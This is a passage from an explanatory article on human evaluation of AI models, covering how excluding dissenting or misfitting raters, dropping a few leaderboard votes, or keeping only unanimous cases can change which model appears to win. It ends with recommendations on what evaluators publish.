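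The researchers also tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness. They trained language models on labels processed by NUTMEG, then checked how well the models predicted the labels given by separate raters from each group. NUTMEG did better than MACE, majority labels and unprocessed labels on politeness, but the differences on offensiveness weren't significant. Nobody knew which of the real labels were careless, so these tests can't show whether NUTMEG identified the right people. Only the artificial data could show that, and every attentive rater in that data agreed with their group by design.

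Real groups are less uniform. Suppose a rater finds jokes about disability insulting because they have a disabled child, but the evaluator has recorded only age, sex and ethnicity. If the rest of the rater's recorded group finds the jokes harmless, NUTMEG will treat this rater's dissent as carelessness and give less weight to their labels on every other subject too. Ivey and colleagues suggest that analysts could group people by how they label instead of by demographics, though they didn't test this. It would help only if enough other raters shared this view. Repeated and damaged outputs could show that a lone dissenter was reading carefully, but NUTMEG doesn't use them.

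## Does excluding raters change which model wins?

An evaluator who can't tell whether dissenting raters are careless can still check whether excluding them affects the result, by comparing the models with and without those raters' scores. Often the same model will win either way, but in a close comparison, excluding a few raters can change the winner.

### Two pools with the same published result

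Suppose ten raters score answers from models A and B on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven score A half a point above B on average, and three score B one point above A. A's average lead is:

$$\frac{7\times 0.5-3\times 1}{10}=0.05$$

This is practically a tie. If the evaluator drops the three for low agreement, A leads by 0.5 and every remaining rater prefers A.

Now suppose the three raters had clicked at random. On average they would give both models the same score. This would dilute A's expected lead among all ten raters to 0.35, and dropping the three would remove that dilution.

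| Raters counted | A's lead if the three prefer B | A's expected lead if the three click at random |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Only the seven | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The published lead is 0.5 both in the case where excluding raters misleads and in the case where it helps, so a reader who sees only that figure can't tell which case it came from.

When the same people score both models, random raters shrink A's lead but don't reverse it on average. Dissenters can reverse it if they prefer B strongly enough. If the three dissenters had preferred B by 1.5 points, B would have led by 0.1, and dropping them would have made A the winner. Random clicking can also change the winner if different people score the two models. Suppose careful raters give A an average of 4.5 and B an average of 4.0, but 40% of A's ratings and none of B's come from people who click at random and average 3. A's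 average falls to 3.9 and B wins.

Infit might not flag the three dissenters. Suppose everyone scores many answers from both models, and the measurement model predicts a variance of 0.8 for each rating. The dissenters' scores are about half a point too low for A's answers and half a point too high for B's, which adds about 0.28 to their average squared residual. If all ten raters are otherwise equally noisy, the dissenters' infit is about 1.2 and the others' about 0.9. If three people clicking at random replaced the dissenters, their infits would be about 1.9. In this example, a limit of 1.5 would exclude the random raters and keep the dissenters, while a rule based on agreement about A and B would exclude the dissenters.

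### Why agreement rises after exclusion

Removing the raters who disagree most leaves a pool that agrees more, whether or not its scores are better. Suppose models A and B are equally good and each of ten raters prefers one or the other by chance. A split of 7 to 3 or wider will occur 34% of the time, so a 7 to 3 split doesn't show that one model is better. But if the evaluator drops the three raters in the minority, the remaining seven agree completely. Seven raters chosen beforehand would all agree by chance only 1.6% of the time, so a standard test that ignores the exclusion would wrongly give a significant result.

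A milder version of this happens when an evaluator ranks raters by agreement and keeps the highest-ranked. Suppose 40 equally good raters each give the pool's usual score 70% of the time. After 20 outputs, some will have matched that score more often by luck. The top 20 raters will average about 78% agreement, but on new outputs they will fall back to 70%. The top 20 after 200 outputs would average only about 73%, because luck matters less over more ratings.

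The split-half check suggested earlier for the essay raters reveals this kind of gain. If the gain disappears on outputs that the evaluator didn't use to choose the raters, it was luck, but a gain that remains could still come from a shared mistake.

To compare models A and B, the evaluator should ideally choose raters using outputs from other models and fix the list before anyone scores A or B. No rater is then excluded for preferring B. Some bias may remain, since a rater who likes short answers might be excluded during selection and would also have preferred B for its short answers.

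### Less noise or more raters?

Excluding noisy raters makes the remaining ratings more precise, but it also leaves fewer of them. For $n$ independent raters whose scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of their average is:

$$SE=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Dropping three of ten raters reduces the standard error only if the variance, $s^2$, falls by more than 30%. In general, the variance must fall by a larger percentage than the number of raters does.

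This gives a rough way to judge an infit limit. Suppose a share $f$ of the pool is noisy, the other raters have an error variance of 1, and the noisy raters have an error variance of $v$. Keeping everyone and dropping the noisy raters give equally precise averages when:

$$\frac{(1-f)+f\,v}{n}=\frac{1}{n(1-f)}\quad\text{so}\quad v=\frac{2-f}{1-f}$$

At that point the average variance in the pool is $1/(1-f)$. Infit is roughly a rater's variance divided by this average, so the noisy raters' infit is about $2-f$. Dropping them improves precision only if their infit is above about 2 when they are few, or above about 1.7 when they make up 30% of the pool. An evaluator who excludes everyone above 1.5 may therefore make the average rating less precise. This fits Linacre's view that values up to 2.0 do no harm.

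The calculation applies to noisy raters whose scores still follow quality. Dropping someone who clicks at random helps whatever their infit.

Bannò and colleagues cut their pool of essay raters from 80 to 12. The 12 agreed with one another much better than the full pool did, but the average of all 80 was probably slightly more stable because it included more raters. If alpha for the overall score is treated as the reliability of one rater, the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives about .97 for the 80 raters and .94 for the 12.

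Excluding raters can also make the standard error misleadingly small, because it is calculated as if the remaining raters had been the whole sample. In the ten-rater example, the raters' leads for A have a standard deviation of 0.72, so the standard error is 0.23, more than four times A's lead of 0.05. The seven raters left after exclusion have identical leads, so their standard error is zero.

A hundred ratings from ten people are also not a hundred independent opinions, because a rater's habits recur from one output to the next. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters. They repeatedly drew samples from existing ratings, including those of the DICES chatbot conversations. One sample represented model A, and they randomly changed some of the labels in another sample to simulate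 a worse model B, so a sound test should find that A is better.

In one version, they drew the same raters for every conversation, and in another they drew raters separately for each conversation, which breaks the link between one person's ratings. With 5,000 ratings and 30% of B's labels changed, the p-value for accuracy against the most common label was .045 with the same raters and .019 with raters drawn separately. Ignoring who gave each rating made the evidence look stronger than it was. For a measure based on the full distribution of labels, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100, the largest they tried.

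Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more raters or more outputs. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per output can make a comparison more reproducible than collecting fewer ratings on more outputs. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the opposite in a narrower comparison, where rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

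The answer may depend partly on what the evaluator reports. When Pandita and colleagues sampled toxic comments in batches that the same people had rated, one rater per comment was enough when the metric was accuracy, but 20 were needed when the metric covered the full distribution of ratings. An evaluator who excludes raters therefore loses more when reporting the distribution of opinions than when reporting a single winner.

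### Results with and without misfitting raters

Research on educational tests gives mixed evidence about how much misfitting raters affect results. *Examining the Impacts of Rater Effects in Performance Assessments* (Wind, 2018) found that rater severity, centrality and misfit substantially affected estimates of students' achievement and decisions about how to classify them. This is a reason to take faulty ratings seriously, but it doesn't show that excluding the raters would have corrected the results.

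Wind and Jones (2018) report more reassuring results in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*. They simulated large assessments in which most raters had few performances in common, and varied the set of ratings that connected them. The estimates for examinees and tasks changed little with the size of this set or how well it fitted the model. The estimates for raters were more sensitive to a smaller set. These results are compatible with the earlier finding, since poor fit in the connecting ratings is a more limited problem than misfit throughout the pool.

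Exclusion also depends on correctly identifying the faulty raters. Guo and Wind found that infit and outfit flagged far too many sound raters and missed many faulty ones. Suppose 20 of 100 raters are faulty, and a rule catches half of them but also flags 15% of the 80 sound raters. It would exclude 10 faulty raters and 12 sound ones.

Guo and Wind set the limits through simulation. In a parametric bootstrap, the analyst generates many artificial sets of ratings from the fitted model and calculates infit for each to find the range that would arise by chance. Their iterative version of this method produced fewer false alarms and detected more faulty raters than the ordinary version or the usual fixed limits. Limits set this way suit the study's design and number of ratings, but a careful rater with an unusual standard can still fall outside them.

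Researchers evaluating AI less often compare results with and without misfitting raters. Cong and colleagues' main finding held in both cases, but it concerned a general pattern across news summaries, which can hold even when excluding raters changes the order of two closely matched models. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted for rater effects without excluding anyone, a different summarization model ranked first.

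Using the median instead of the mean can have the same effect as excluding raters. In the ten-rater example, A's median lead is 0.5, the same as after exclusion. The evaluator keeps all ten raters, but the size of the minority's preference for B no longer affects the result. *Investigating the Judges Performance in a National Competition of Sport Dance* (Anderlucci, Lubisco and Mignani, 2021) describes a scoring system that uses medians in the final round to limit the influence of judges who want to favour or penalise a competitor. The median is useful protection against a biased judge, but it is a poor summary of a real division of opinion.

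### How few votes can change a leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, users see two models' answers to their question and vote for the better one. The website turns the votes into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Rasch model. If $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the scores of models $i$ and $j$, the log-odds that $i$ wins are:

$$\ln\left(\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)}\right)=\theta_i-\theta_j$$

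Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. They then removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead and refitted the ranking model without them. Refitting confirms the changes they report, but the method can miss other small sets of votes that would also change the ranking.

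| Comparison | Judged by | Removals that changed the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |
| NBA basketball games | Match results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |

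In the Chatbot Arena votes, an older set, two versions of GPT-4 were almost level at the top. Removing two votes moved the second-placed version into first place. In those votes, it had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The basketball results are nearly as sensitive, although nobody had to judge who won. This sensitivity mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. MT-bench was more robust, perhaps because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But it also had only six models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better raters.

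Even so, the two decisive votes are the kind that a fit rule might remove. GPT-5.1 classified both preferences as atypical when Huang and colleagues used it to review them. If a strong model is expected to beat a weak one 95% of the time, a loss has a standardised residual of about −4.4, far beyond the usual limit of −2. A person who cast only a few votes, including one of these, could easily look like a misfit.

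Removing surprising votes would also systematically favour strong models, because their surprising results against weak opponents are all losses. If a strong model won 95% of its comparisons with a weak opponent, removing the losses would raise its win rate to 100%, even though some losses were expected. The leaderboard would then exaggerate the differences between strong and weak models.

Careless votes can change rankings too. Huang and colleagues describe a study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. An evaluator therefore can't assume that keeping every vote is neutral.

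### Tests restricted to agreed cases

An evaluator can exclude the outputs that raters disagree about instead of excluding raters. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) show how much easier this can make a test in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. They introduced UPHELD, a collection of dialogues by professional writers. AI models suggested the next turn at each point in a dialogue, and five people judged whether each suggestion was reasonable and how closely it matched the writer's version in content and style.

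The researchers then tested AI models as judges of the same suggestions. For a judge that answered yes or no, agreement with the most common human score depended strongly on how many people had chosen that score.

| People who gave the most common score | AI judge's agreement with that score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | .755 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | .80 |
| 5 of 5 | .93 |

All five people agreed on only about a quarter of the cases. A test restricted to those cases would give .93, compared with about .80 to .83 for the whole set, based on the figures in the table. Agreement was also highest on randomly chosen replies and rewordings of the writer's own reply, both of which the researchers had added as checks. These are unusually easy to judge, so the agreed cases don't represent the replies that a working AI judge would have to assess.

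The restriction can also change which automatic evaluator ranks first. The table shows how each evaluator's scores correlate with human scores for content. Linear regression and the support vector machine are statistical methods that combine several automatic measures, while ROUGE-L measures only how much wording two replies share in the same order.

| Automatic evaluator | All cases | Most people agreed | All five agreed |
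|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | .47 | .73 | .77 |
| Support vector machine | .35 | .69 | .89 |
| Yes-or-no AI judge | .33 | .59 | .83 |
| ROUGE-L | .33 | .59 | .68 |

Linear regression is clearly ahead on all cases but ranks third on those where all five people agreed. The AI judge is level with ROUGE-L on all cases but well ahead of it on the unanimous ones. An evaluator choosing between these methods could therefore reach different conclusions from the same ratings, depending on which cases are included.

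Raters sometimes disagree about cases they don't find hard. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of how to test AI models that evaluate AI agents, three people compared 150 pairs and said how certain they were. Agreement (alpha) was .545 on the 41 pairs where all three felt certain and .270 on the rest. But when the researchers' filter discarded pairs that had split the raters, average confidence rose only from 1.49 to 1.51 out of 2, so the filter was mostly removing disagreement rather than doubt. A test made only of the remaining pairs can show whether an AI judge reproduces shared opinions, but not how it handles cases where confident people disagree.

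Excluding dissenting raters leaves the contested outputs in the test but makes it look as if people agreed on them. An AI judge may do no better on these outputs than before. A reader who sees high human agreement could wrongly blame the AI judge for errors on outputs that people had disagreed about.

### What an evaluator should publish

The evaluator should fix the exclusion rule before seeing which model is ahead. Otherwise they can easily, even unintentionally, choose the rule that gives the expected winner, because the usual limits for infit vary and Anderlucci and colleagues mention stricter ones for important decisions. The evaluator should specify the statistic, the limits, the minimum number of ratings, and whether to refit the model and apply the limits again.

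Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th on each measure of rater behaviour, to identify people who need help. That is a reasonable use, but the rule would be a poor one for exclusion, even though it is clearly stated. It would remove about 5% of a large pool on each measure even if everyone had rated well, and it would miss most of the careless raters if they made up 40% of the pool.

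The published results should also give the number of raters removed for each reason. Failing an attention check, finishing too quickly and having a high infit are different kinds of evidence, and a single total for "low-quality raters" combines them. If the evaluator has recorded the raters' backgrounds, exclusion rates by group would show whether the rule changed whose opinions counted. Reporting how many ratings each model lost also helps, since uneven losses can affect the comparison.

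Most importantly, the evaluator should report the models' scores with and without the excluded raters, with a standard error for each. If the winner and the margin barely change, readers don't need to decide whether the exclusions were right. If they do change, the evaluator should say so beside the main result. Huang and colleagues recommend checking how few votes would change a leaderboard's ranking before publishing it. Their check took under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

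Other researchers can test different exclusion rules only if they have every rating, including the excluded ones, and codes showing which ratings came from the same person. Pandita and colleagues point out that evaluations usually lack such codes. The codes don't need to identify anyone.

In the ten-rater example, a fair report would give A's lead as 0.05 among all ten raters, with a standard error of 0.23, and as 0.50 without the three who disagreed most. It would also include whether those three passed their attention checks and scored the same answers similarly when they rated them again. If they did both, the evaluator should report that the raters were divided and that the comparison found no clear winner.
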